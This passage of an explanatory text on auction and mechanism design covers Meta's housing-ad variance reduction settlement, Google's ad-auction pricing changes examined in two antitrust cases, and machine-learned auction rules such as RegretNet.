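The same skew can occur when men and women are equally likely to click. If the job ad is worth 0.25 for everyone, but competing ads are worth 0.30 for women and 0.20 for men, the job ad again reaches only men. Ali and colleagues found that both predicted relevance and such market effects contributed to the skew.

The platform's predictions may be accurate in both cases. If the advertiser or the public wants men and women to have an equal chance of seeing a job ad, the problem is that the objective rewards expected clicks. Better predictions could make the skew worse.

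### The Meta settlement

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads. It agreed to build a *variance reduction system*, which compares the people who see an ad with everyone the advertiser targeted. For each group *g*, let *e*(*g*) be its share of all the ads that the targeted users saw in the previous 30 days, and *d*(*g*) its share of the times Meta showed this particular ad. The settlement defines variance as

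½ Σ |*e*(*g*) − *d*(*g*)|.

If women account for half of the first total and 60% of the second, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Of the housing ads that Meta shows at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance of 10% or less by gender, and 81% must have a variance of 10% or less by race. Meta estimates race from users' surnames and ZIP codes.

The system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. In the earlier example, multiplying the bid by more than 1.5 for women would let the ad reach them. Multiplying it by less than 0.75 for men would also make the two groups equal, but then nobody would see the ad. Making groups equal by taking something away from the better-off group is called *leveling down*, and the settlement does not forbid it.

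Imana and colleagues tested the system on 36 pairs of otherwise identical ads for products such as hair care and college courses. They switched the system on by labeling one ad in each pair as a housing ad. They measured variance by race in 18 of the pairs. It exceeded 10% in all 18 without the system. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was usually low even without the system.

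But with the system on, the ads reached about 10% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid about 12% more for each person reached. In four of six tests of the hair-care ad, both groups saw less of it. Meta had met its target for balance partly by showing the ads to fewer people.

The tests have limits. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of ads with the system on. This averaging tends to make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were. They also showed the two ads in each pair to different audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so other advertisers may have affected the results. Neither problem easily explains why reach fell and costs rose across so many pairs.

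### What the settlement counts

The settlement counts how often Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance by gender can be zero. Large and small ads also count equally toward the target. Imana and colleagues analyzed data on about 33,000 political ads and found that Meta could exempt 79% of all ad impressions from the race target by exempting only the largest 19% of ads. They have no evidence that Meta chooses ads this way, but the settlement allows it.

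These are flaws in the objective if the settlement's purpose was to help more people find housing. Imana and colleagues tried splitting an ad's budget between groups instead. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

Choosing the baseline involves a value judgment that better engineering cannot resolve. If women make up half of the targeted users but see 60% of the ads on Meta, the settlement's target is an audience that is 60% female. Someone else might reasonably prefer an audience that is half female, or one that matches the people looking for a home.

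Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads but may apply weaker standards to them. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-care ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without the system. They ran this comparison with only one ad, on three audiences.

As of mid-2025, Meta was reporting its housing results every four months to an outside reviewer, Guidehouse. Meta had proposed Guidehouse and was paying it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, but it runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. It can therefore confirm that Meta's own figures meet the targets, but it can't determine whether more people saw the ads.

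## Online ad auctions, 1997–2026: operators tune their own rules

Meta adjusts bids for housing ads because a legal settlement requires it to, but operators also change their ad auctions to earn more. A search engine sells advertising space, designs the auction and runs it. The FCC did all three in its spectrum auctions, but it published the rules before each sale, whereas a search engine can change its rules between searches without telling the bidders. Two antitrust cases against Google have made public how it did this.

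### Bids that climbed and collapsed

When online advertising began in 1994, advertisers negotiated contracts for a fixed number of showings, typically for a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and bought by Yahoo, began auctioning the positions beside search results. Advertisers bid for clicks from people who had searched for a particular word. GoTo listed the ads in order of their bids, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked its ad.

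*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) shows why this first-price auction was unstable. Suppose the top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. A click is worth $10 to the first advertiser, $4 to the second and $2 to the third. If the third bids $2, the second bids $2.01 to get a position, and the first bids $2.02 to stay above it. The second advertiser would rather have the top position at $2.03, so it raises its bid, and the first then bids $2.04.

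The climb stops at about $3, where the second advertiser would make 200 × (4 − 3) = $200 an hour in the top position, almost exactly what it makes in the lower one at $2.01. So it drops back to $2.01, the first advertiser follows it down to $2.02, and the climb starts again.

Advertisers could change their bids at any time, so they had a reason to buy software that did it automatically. The software helped its owner outmaneuver rivals but created nothing of value. It could also cost the search engine money. If only the first advertiser has a fast program, the second gains nothing by raising its bid, because the program will outbid it at once and leave it paying more for the same position. The second advertiser therefore stays at $2.01, and the first pays about $2 for clicks worth $10 to it.

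### Paying the next advertiser's bid

Google introduced a different rule, the *generalized second-price auction*, in February 2002, and Yahoo later adopted it. Each advertiser pays just enough to keep its position above the next bidder, which in the simplest version is the next advertiser's bid plus a cent. Advertisers no longer need to keep lowering their bids to just above a rival's, because the auction already sets their price there.

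If the three advertisers in the example bid honestly, the first pays $4 a click and the second pays $2, ignoring the extra cent. The search engine collects $800 an hour from the first and $200 from the second. Neither advertiser can do better by changing its bid.

Google mentioned Vickrey in its marketing materials and promised that "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory" would spare advertisers the feeling of having paid too much. But Vickrey's argument for honest bidding covers a single object, and a page of search results has several positions. Suppose the top advertiser values a click at $10, and the first position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. If the advertiser bids honestly, it pays $4 a click and makes 200 × (10 − 4) = $1,200 an hour. If it bids only $3, it falls to the second position, pays $2 a click and makes 199 × (10 − 2) = $1,592. With these values, it gains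 by underbidding whenever the second position gets more than 150 clicks an hour, so the auction is not strategy-proof.

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism* (VCG), an extension of Vickrey's rule, would make it safe for advertisers to bid their true values. It charges each advertiser for the harm its presence does to the others. In the original example, the first advertiser pushes the second down a position, so the second loses 100 clicks worth $4 each. It also pushes the third off the page, so the third loses 100 clicks worth $2 each. The first advertiser therefore pays $400 + $200 = $600 an hour, compared with $800 under Google's rule.

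That comparison assumes that advertisers bid the same under both rules, which they have no reason to do. In one equilibrium of Google's auction, the second advertiser bids $3 instead of $4, and the first then pays 200 × 3 = $600, the same as under VCG. Edelman and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with VCG payments always exists in their model. It is also the least profitable for the search engine among the equilibria in which no advertiser wants to trade places with the one directly above it.

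They suggested that Google and Yahoo had not switched to VCG because it was hard to explain and its effect on revenue was uncertain. Advertisers accustomed to bidding below their true values might also take time to stop, and the search engines would earn less until they did.

### How Google ranks ads

Yahoo at first ranked ads by bid alone, so a high bidder could hold the top position even if few people clicked on its ad. Google multiplied each bid by a quality score, which was originally just the ad's estimated click rate. Google later added other factors, such as the relevance of the ad's text and the quality of the advertiser's webpage, which made the score harder for outsiders to check.

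In an internal presentation, Google staff explained that the company auctions each position separately and gives every ad a score called its *long-term value*. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled in the government's antitrust case over Google's search business. His ruling gives the formula in simplified form:

long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − cost of annoying users.

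An ad needs a score above zero to appear, and the ad with the highest score gets the position. For each click, the winner pays the lowest bid that would have matched the runner-up's score. That price is the sum of the runner-up's score and the winner's annoyance cost, divided by the winner's predicted click rate.

Ignoring the annoyance cost, suppose advertiser A bids $4 with a predicted click rate of 0.10, while B bids $3 with a rate of 0.08. A's score is 0.40 and B's is 0.24, so A wins and pays 0.24/0.10 = $2.40 a click. Now suppose Google artificially raises B's rate to 0.10. B's score becomes 0.30, and A pays $3 a click, 25% more than before, even though neither advertiser changed its bid.

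Raising the runner-up's predicted click rate has the same effect on the price as the false bid Vickrey warned about, but the operator doesn't have to invent a bid because it decides how to calculate the score. Click predictions also influence who sees an ad, as Facebook's skewed delivery of job ads showed.

### Squashing and format pricing

Google called one such adjustment *squashing*. It narrows the gap between ads' predicted click rates, usually by raising the lower one. The presentation on the auction described a version of squashing as a recent pricing innovation.

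Economists often model squashing by raising every click rate to a power below one. With a square root, A's rate of 0.10 becomes 0.316 and B's rate of 0.08 becomes 0.283. A still wins, but its price rises from $2.40 to 3 × 0.283/0.316 = $2.68.

Squashing doesn't always raise revenue. If B bids $4.50, A wins under the ordinary formula and pays $3.60 a click, which earns Google 0.10 × 3.60 = $0.36 each time it shows the ad. If Google treats B's click rate as 0.10, B wins and pays $4 a click. But people still click B's ad only 8% of the time, so Google earns 0.08 × 4 = $0.32. An operator has to experiment to find out how much squashing is profitable.

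If there were only one position to sell and the adjusted click rates did not depend on bids, honest bidding would still be the best strategy under squashing. Strategy-proofness would not have protected A from paying more, because it does not limit which rule the operator chooses.

*Format pricing* charged advertisers for features that make an ad more prominent, such as extra links. Suppose such links raise A's click rate from 0.10 to 0.12 while B still bids $3 with a rate of 0.08. Under the ordinary formula, A's price falls from $2.40 a click to 0.24/0.12 = $2. A pays the same $0.24 per showing as before and gets the additional clicks free. If Google kept the price at $2.40, A would pay about $0.29 per showing.

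This gave advertisers a reason to turn the features off. Google's staff said one advantage of the rule they proposed next was that it gave advertisers no such reason.

### Random swaps

In 2019 Google added a randomized generalized second-price auction, known internally as rGSP. When the top two ads have close scores, the auction sometimes gives the runner-up the better position. Wang (2019), in *AQER Notes*, recorded that Google's ad quality team reviewed the plan that October.

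Under the ordinary rule, an advertiser that already holds the top position gains nothing from a higher bid. With random swaps, a higher bid improves its chance of keeping that position. Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks and the second gets 60. If the chance of a swap is 40%, the top-scoring advertiser can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 clicks. If a higher bid cuts that chance to 10%, the advertiser can expect 96. Google can charge for the 12 additional clicks, although the page has no more room for ads. Its staff described the auction as creating "virtual positions" between the real ones.

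At the 2023 trial in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a government lawyer asked Adam Juda, a Google vice president, whether an advertiser had to bid 3.7 times higher than the next bidder to avoid a swap. Juda said only that it was possible. Judge Mehta's ruling gives the figure as "370% more", which overstates a factor of 3.7. If two ads have equal click rates and the rival bids $3, a bid 3.7 times as large is $11.10, or 270% more, while a bid 370% more is $14.10.

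Google had reasons for the change besides revenue. Random swaps keep one ad from always beating a nearly equal rival. They also act as small experiments, because showing an ad in different positions helps separate its appeal from the effect of its position. But when someone at the review asked whether this exploration improved quality, a colleague said he hadn't seen that it did. That was the team's view at the time, so it does not rule out later improvements.

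The evidence on prices conflicts. Google's *Impact of Polyjuice (rGSP) launch on Call Ads and Formats* (2019) reported that the new auction led to an "increase in prices across all ads". Juda disagreed at the trial, recalling that the cost per click had fallen for roughly 40% of clicks. Both statements could be true if the document was referring to the average price, which can rise even when many clicks become cheaper.

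Another internal memo, titled "Randomization we can explain to advertisers", described "the ability to raise prices" in small steps over time as one attraction of the approach. Its writers did not want to tell advertisers that Google randomized, because of how that would look. Juda probably wrote a comment on the memo, which predicted a bad reception if he had to say at a marketing event that Google randomly disabled low bidders. He thought Google could "tell a good story" by describing an auction focused on clicks. At the trial he denied that this message was inaccurate.

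According to the same memo, Google had already stopped telling advertisers that they paid the minimum needed to beat the runner-up, the defining rule of the generalized second-price auction. Instead, it told them that their price depended on their competition and on a minimum score, which left it freer to change how it set prices.

### Finding out what advertisers would pay

Google ran experiments to learn how far it could raise prices. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, explained that Google raised or lowered some advertisers' prices and watched how its revenue changed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* quotes him as saying the experiments showed that a 10% price increase would raise revenue by 5%. By that estimate, advertisers would buy only about 4.5% fewer clicks. Mehta likewise found that about half of the initial revenue gains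 lasted.

He also found that Google tried to keep its increases within the normal fluctuation of auction prices so that advertisers would not notice them. In notes from 2017, Google staff wrote that a 10% increase was believed safe because prices already varied so much from week to week. Advertisers responsible for half of all spending saw changes of more than 10%. An earlier change had raised mobile prices by 20% on average, and Google had heard no complaints after increases of 15%.

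In a Google study, 85% of the explanations advertisers gave for price changes involved something other than Google, such as competition, the season or their own decisions. This suggests that advertisers would have had trouble detecting a change in the rules from their bills. Many of the explanations may have been correct, since competition and seasons do affect auction prices, so the figure doesn't measure how many advertisers Google had fooled.

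Small price increases can also add up. Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's ads business, testified that some changes had raised the typical advertiser's prices by 5%. Five such changes in a row would raise prices by almost 28%. In a strategy document that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) released as evidence, Google staff warned that cumulative price changes were the largest source of complaints. They recommended common pricing principles for all major changes.

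The revelation principle assumes that the designer commits to the rules, but Google kept changing its own. In notes from 2017, Google estimated that an advertiser was paying at least 20% less than it was willing to pay. According to one comment, the right amount "under perfect prices" was a penny less than the breaking point. An advertiser that bid honestly under one version of the auction could not know how Google would use those bids to design the next.

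### Google's reasons and the court's answer

Google said that it was improving its auction and that better ads were worth more to advertisers. Juda testified that his team tried to show people ads that would interest them, which helped users and advertisers. Asked whether the team sometimes tried to raise prices, he said it aimed to find "better prices or more fair prices", which were higher than the old ones.

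Mehta did not accept better quality as a sufficient explanation. He found that Google could profitably raise text ad prices without considering what its rivals charged, and that the main limit on its pricing was the risk of complaints and bad publicity. Google had said during the case that it did not regularly compare its ad prices with other sellers' prices. Juda could not recall anyone at the company analyzing search ad prices on Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

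Google could not attribute its prices entirely to advertisers' bids either. Hal Varian, its chief economist, agreed that a monopolist could influence an auction by changing its algorithm, because then "you get a different answer". In 2019, when search revenue was below target, managers declared an internal emergency called a "code yellow" and looked for changes that would increase it. Dischler testified that he had wanted to get creative to "make our quarter". Revenue therefore influenced which changes Google pursued, though it may not have been the only reason for any particular one.

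Mehta ruled that Google broke the law by paying for exclusive agreements that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers, which protected its monopoly. He treated the price increases as evidence of monopoly power, but the ruling did not make squashing or random swaps illegal. A search engine with strong competitors might also squash click rates, but it would risk losing advertisers if prices rose too far.

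### Google as auctioneer and bidder

The second antitrust case concerned display ads, the banners and boxes on news sites and other webpages. A publisher uses a program called an *ad server* to decide which ad fills each space. The server can offer the space through several *ad exchanges*, which hold auctions among advertisers. Google owned the leading ad server (DFP), a large exchange (AdX), and tools advertisers used to place bids. It therefore ran a competition among exchanges that included its own.

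The federal government and 17 states brought the case, according to FindLaw's copy of the *Memorandum Opinion*. On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal district court in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and illegally tied its products in the two markets together. She rejected a claim about a third market, for networks that serve advertisers. Several of the practices she examined were auction rules that favored Google's exchange, AdX.

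The first was called *First Look*. DFP ranked other exchanges by the average price they had paid and let AdX buy a space by beating that average. Suppose a rival exchange had paid an average of $2 but would pay $5 to reach a particular visitor. AdX could win the space for slightly more than $2 before the rival had a chance to bid.

Publishers responded with *header bidding*, in which a webpage collects live bids from other exchanges before it contacts Google's server. But Google's AdX exchange still had a *Last Look*, meaning it could see the best outside bid before deciding whether to beat it. Google's *Proposal* (2016) explained that AdX had an advantage because it paid the second-highest bid when it won, while other exchanges paid their own bids when they won.

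Suppose an advertiser on a rival exchange values a space at $5 but bids $3, because it has to pay whatever it bids. An advertiser on AdX that values the space at $3.50 wins it for about $3, even though the rival's advertiser values it more. If the rival's advertiser had known that someone else would pay up to $3.50, it could have bid $3.60 and still made a profit, and the publisher would have earned more.

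The staff proposed that Google give up Last Look and hold one first-price auction for all the exchanges. In 2019 Google moved its display auctions to first-price bidding, the design that search engines had abandoned because of bidding cycles. Buyers again had to guess how far to bid below their true values, often with software that learned from earlier auctions. But a winner in a first-price auction can easily check that it paid its own bid, while in a second-price auction it has to trust the operator's report of the second price.

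Publishers mostly welcomed the change as fairer and more transparent, according to AdExchanger's *DOJ vs Google Day Four*. Google introduced it together with *Unified Pricing Rules*, which publishers disliked. Many had set a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges, partly to avoid depending too much on Google, and the new rules forbade this. The Justice Department argued that Google had combined the two changes to make the pricing rules easier to accept. In internal slides, Google described unified pricing as "leveling the playing field" and reported 39% more ad showings and 8% more revenue in a test involving one of its own buying tools.

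### What the courts ordered

Both courts had to decide whether Google could keep writing the rules of its auctions and, if so, who would watch it.

| | Search case | Display-ad case |
|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | Final judgment, December 2025 | Remedies decision, September 2026 |
| What the judge refused | Sale of the Chrome browser; ban on payments for default placement | Sale of AdX; publication of DFP's auction code |
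| Main order about auctions | Report changes in the rules | Treat rival exchanges like AdX |
| Who watches Google | Technical committee | Monitor and technical committee |

The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia requires Google to periodically report changes in its text-ad auction to a technical committee and the governments that sued. For each change, Google must supply its public announcement or explain why none is necessary. The governments may challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate. A public announcement ordered under this process must not reveal trade secrets.

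Such a report could reveal a change like the random swaps of 2019, but might miss smaller adjustments. The judgment covers only changes that meet "certain parameters", which it left the governments to propose after the committee's appointment. If these parameters set a minimum size for each change, a series of small price increases could stay below it. Google also doesn't have to report experiments on part of its traffic, so an advertiser could pay an experimental price without the committee hearing about it. Google must, however, report any changes to the auction that result from these experiments.

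Disclosure also does little for advertisers who have nowhere else to go. The judgment addresses this separately by requiring Google to supply its text ads to qualified competitors under five-year licenses, on financial terms no worse than it offers others. A rival search engine could then earn money from Google's ads while building its own business. Mehta refused to make Google share its advertising data, explaining in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the governments had not shown how this would increase competition.

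In the display case, the governments wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code that DFP uses to choose a winner. Brinkema refused both on September 2, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Publishing the code would have let publishers see how DFP compared offers. A sale would have ended Google's conflict of interest as both auctioneer and bidder, but the new owner of AdX could still have adjusted the exchange's rules to raise revenue.

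Montoya (2026), in the critical commentary *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, summarizes Judge Brinkema's reasons for rejecting a breakup. Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex and that requiring Google to share data and work with competitors could achieve the same purpose. She also noted that AI might disrupt the display-ad market, and objected that the governments had not secured a buyer for AdX, although potential buyers had testified that they could not commit to a purchase before examining the business.

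Under the decision, DFP must work with other exchanges the same way it works with AdX and share live auction data with them. Google's main buying tool for smaller advertisers must not favor AdX or DFP unless that serves the advertiser's instructions about returns. The obligations last six years, though the governments had asked for 15. They do not cover DV360, the tool that large advertisers use.

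These duties address the favoritism behind First Look and Last Look more directly than a list of banned practices would. But Montoya points out that Brinkema gave little weight to the governments' evidence that Google replaced one unfair policy with another whenever customers objected. In 2019, for example, Google gave up Last Look and introduced Unified Pricing Rules at about the same time. A monitor has to recognize a new form of favoritism after Google introduces it, while a separate owner of DFP would have had no reason to favor AdX.

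Some of Google's competitors and customers do not see the decision as a defeat. The head of PubMatic, a rival exchange, said the decision would open both sides of the market to competition for the first time in about 15 years. Jason Kint, who leads the publishers' association Digital Content Next, argued that data from the auctions had been the most valuable thing at stake (Rijo, 2026, *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*). Both stand to benefit from access to Google's data, and both commented before anyone could see whether Google would comply.

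### Appeals and compliance

Neither case is over. In the search case, the federal and state governments asked the appeals court in July 2026 to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict, arguing that it won its position through "competition on the merits" and that antitrust law never forbids such competition, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

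In the display case, Brinkema gave the parties 30 days to submit a joint final judgment. The Justice Department praised the remedies but did not rule out appealing her refusal to break up the business (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). By October, publishers suing Google for damages in New York were urging a judge not to let Google's appeal delay their trial (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

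The public arguments in the search appeal have centered on the monopoly finding and payments for default placement, not on the auction reports. Google and the governments also disagree about how to carry out the existing order. In October 2026 Google told the district court that the governments' demands were unreasonable and went beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. How much the auction reports reveal will depend on details that the judgment left for later, including which changes Google has to report and how often.

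## Rules designed by machine learning, 2002–2026

In automated mechanism design, a computer searches for the rule, whereas Google's engineers wrote each new auction rule themselves and ran experiments to measure its revenue. People still choose what the rule should maximize, so the method cannot settle disputes over goals, like those about livers and housing ads. But it has found good rules for problems that economists could not solve by hand. It has also produced rules that seemed almost strategy-proof only because nobody had searched hard enough for ways to profit by lying.

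### Choosing a rule by optimization

In 2002 Conitzer and Sandholm considered only settings without money. Conitzer's *Open problem* (2026) sets out a version with payments. The computer receives the probability of each combination of preferences (*types*), a list of possible outcomes, and the value of each outcome to each type.

For every combination *θ* of types, the computer chooses the probability of each outcome and a payment for each participant. Let *P*(*θ*) be the probability of that combination and *W*(*θ*) the total value participants can expect from the outcome. Let *U*(*i*, *r*) be what participant *i* gains, payments included, when the true types are *θ* but the reports are *r*. The computer has to

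maximize Σ *P*(*θ*) *W*(*θ*) over all *θ*,

subject to *U*(*i*, *θ*) ≥ 0 and *U*(*i*, *θ*) ≥ *U*(*i*, *θ′*), for every *i*, every *θ*, and every *θ′* that differs from *θ* only in *i*'s report.

The first constraint makes the rule individually rational, and the second makes it strategy-proof. Conitzer's version also requires the payments to add up to zero.

A designer can also ask the computer for the rule that earns the most revenue. Suppose a seller has one object, and the only buyer values it at 40 or 100 with equal probability. The seller cannot charge each type its full value, because a buyer with a value of 100 would report 40. If the seller accepts 40 from the low type, it cannot charge the high type more, so it earns 40. If it sells only to a buyer who reports 100, it can charge 100 and earn 50 on average. The computer would therefore return a fixed price of 100, although nobody had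 told it to consider fixed prices. If the lower value were 60, it would return a price of 60.

The problem quickly becomes too large to solve because it needs a separate constraint for every possible lie in every combination of types. Suppose two bidders each have one of five possible values for each of three items. Each bidder then has 5³ = 125 types, which makes 15,625 combinations and about 4 million constraints. Dütting, Feng and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve a problem of this size in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017). With ten possible values per item, there would be a million combinations and about 2 billion constraints.

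Finding the best rule is easier if the rule may use lotteries, because the problem is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. If the rule must name a definite outcome for every set of reports, the problem is often NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this for rules without payments, even with only two participants. Allowing lotteries also never worsens the best achievable result on the objective, and sometimes improves it. But Conitzer notes that randomized rules would be unacceptable in many real applications, and France abandoned its university lottery.

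### An auction made of neural networks

In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out how a seller can earn the most from a single item when bidders' values are independent. Nobody has a general solution even for two bidders and two items. Dütting and colleagues looked for approximate solutions with RegretNet, a system that replaces the long list of types and outcomes with two neural networks.

Both networks take the bids as input. The first outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, scaled so that the probabilities for an item never add up to more than 1. The second outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value she reported for what she receives. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than her items are worth to her, so the auction is individually rational by design.

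It is not strategy-proof by design. Instead, training penalizes *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. If *v* is the bidder's true set of values, *v′* any false report and *u* her payoff with the other bids held fixed, then

regret = E[max *u*(*v′*) − *u*(*v*)],

where the maximum is over all false reports and E is the average over the values that all the bidders might have. If regret is zero, honesty is always best.

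Dütting and colleagues trained the networks on 640,000 sets of values drawn at random. For each set, the program searches for every bidder's most profitable lie by changing a false bid in small steps that raise her payoff. It then adjusts both networks to lower

−revenue + Σ *λ*(*i*) regret(*i*) + (*ρ*/2) (Σ regret(*i*))².

The weights *λ*(*i*) increase as long as bidder *i* has any regret. Training therefore concentrates on revenue at first and on honesty later.

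The researchers tested the method on cases where economists had already proved which auction was best. Regret was below 0.001 in all of them.

| One buyer, two items | Best possible revenue | RegretNet's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Wants both; each worth 0 to 1 | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Wants both; one worth 4 to 16, the other 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Wants only one; each worth 0 to 1 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
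| Wants only one; each worth 2 to 3 | 2.137 | 2.137 |

In the first case, RegretNet earned more than any strategy-proof auction can, but only because its auction was not quite strategy-proof. With two bidders and two items, where the optimum is unknown, it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier computer-designed auction. It took about nine hours on the problem that had taken the linear program 69 hours. The linear program had to round every value to one of five levels, which gave its rule a regret of 0.019.

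### Looking harder for profitable lies

A regret of 0.001 is an average, so it could mean that every bidder can gain 0.001 by lying, or that one bidder in a hundred can gain 0.1. But the formula assumes that a bidder knows everyone else's bid when she chooses her lie. In a sealed auction she usually doesn't, so she would gain less.

The reported figure also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for lies. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the searches behind several published results. RegretNet's search started from 1,000 random false bids for each set of values, but the search for a later network, RegretFormer, started from only one. The 2026 paper's own search first found the best lie about each item separately, then used those lies as starting points for a search over all the items together. Its results for three bidders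 and ten items were as follows.

| Network | Published search | Better search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's published regret figure held up, but RegretFormer's true regret was at least 70 times its published figure. RegretFormer appeared to earn about 12% more than RegretNet, but that revenue assumes that bidders tell the truth, and they would have had a strong reason to lie. ALGnet's published regret figure was also wrong, because a bidder could gain 0.0022 by lying about only one item.

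Training can penalize only the lies that its search finds, so a network can score well on estimated regret even when a bidder who searches harder could gain a lot by lying. The designers wanted an auction in which bidders gain nothing by lying, but the objective they could compute was a low estimate of regret, and with a weak search, a low estimate did not mean that lying was unprofitable.

### Guarantees that hold for every bid

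Other researchers have tried to make learned rules exactly strategy-proof. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, did this for single-item auctions in which one bidder's value helps predict another's. They relied on Myerson's result that any *monotone* rule for choosing the winner is strategy-proof if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. A rule is monotone if a winner who raises her bid still wins.

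When bidders' values are independent, Myerson's method scores each bid by the revenue that bidder would add and gives the item to the bidder with the highest score. When values are correlated, a higher bid also changes what the seller infers about the other bidders. Raising a bid can then increase a rival's score enough to make the bidder who raised it lose, in which case the rule is no longer monotone.

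Guo and colleagues trained a very small network to imitate this flawed rule. Because the network was too small to copy the rule's irregularities, it often learned a monotone version. They used an exact optimization method to search all possible bids, not just a sample, for violations. If they found one, they added it to the training data or raised the winner's price until the violation disappeared. In their main comparison, revenue was on average 0.26% below an upper limit that even the best strategy-proof auction may not reach. Their exactly strategy-proof version of RegretNet was 2.7% below the same limit.

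The exact check works only on small networks, and the method covers only auctions of a single item or of identical items where each bidder wants one. For auctions of several different items, Guo and colleagues cite GemNet, a 2024 system that gives each bidder a menu of priced options and adjusts the prices so that two bidders never choose the same item.

A matching rule's structure can guarantee that nobody gains by lying about their preferences. In *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples*, Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) trained a network to put people in order using only public facts about them. Each person in turn then gets their favorite remaining partner, which is how Chicago's selective high schools assign places to applicants. People's rankings don't affect when their own turn comes, so lying cannot help them. Public facts may be easier to manipulate than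 this method assumes, since a family can move to another address.

Maruo and colleagues trained the network on examples of good matchings, so officials would not have to state an objective. That could help when officials recognize a fair result but cannot write a formula for it. But a network that learns from past decisions may copy their faults. The tests used synthetic data, so they do not show how well the method would capture what real officials want.

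### Readable rules and a new theorem

Bidders would have trouble understanding an auction rule that consists of thousands of neural network weights. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) had a language model write the rule as a short Python program instead. The model starts from a trivial rule, such as one that never sells the item, and proposes changes. Code written by the researchers then raises the winner's price wherever the rule is not monotone, calculates the payments and estimates the revenue by simulation. The best programs become the starting point for the next round.

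A rule that needs a lot of correction earns little, because the corrected price is often more than anyone will pay. The search therefore favors rules that were nearly strategy-proof before correction. Liu and colleagues report that the method rediscovered auctions with a minimum price and, in special cases, Myerson's optimal auction. This is a useful check but a weak test of originality, because the language model's training data probably described both.

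Learned rules can also help economists prove theorems. In *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025) looked for the best way to sell *n* items to a buyer who wants only one. They ran RegretNet on cases with two or three items, and the results suggested charging the same price for every item.

If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, all *n* values fall below a single price *p* with probability *pⁿ*, and the buyer then buys nothing. The seller's expected revenue is therefore *p*(1 − *pⁿ*), which is largest when *p* = (*n* + 1)^(−1/*n*). For two items, the best price is about 0.577 and the expected revenue is just under 0.385, in line with RegretNet's result in the earlier table.

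Hashimoto and colleagues proved that neither different prices nor a lottery would earn more, which this calculation alone does not show. They derived an upper limit on revenue that the single price reaches. The theorem covers any number of items. It also holds for a family of cases in which some items tend to be worth more than others, where a seller might have expected to charge more for the better ones. If values lie between *c* and *c* + 1 instead, a single price is best only when *c* is below a threshold that depends on the number of items. The proofs do not rely on the network, so its small errors cannot affect them.

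### Taxing simulated workers

RegretNet assumes the designer knows how likely each set of values is. A government that sets taxes also has to predict how much people will work once the taxes change. *The AI Economist* (2020) addressed this by training a tax planner together with simulated workers. In a simple video game, the workers gather wood and stone, trade them and earn income by building houses. Some are better builders than others. The workers learn by trial and error to balance after-tax income against labor.

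The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the workers share the revenue equally. The planner also learns by trial and error. Its reward is equality multiplied by productivity, which is measured as total income before tax. Compared with no taxes, its taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the reward rose by about 31%.

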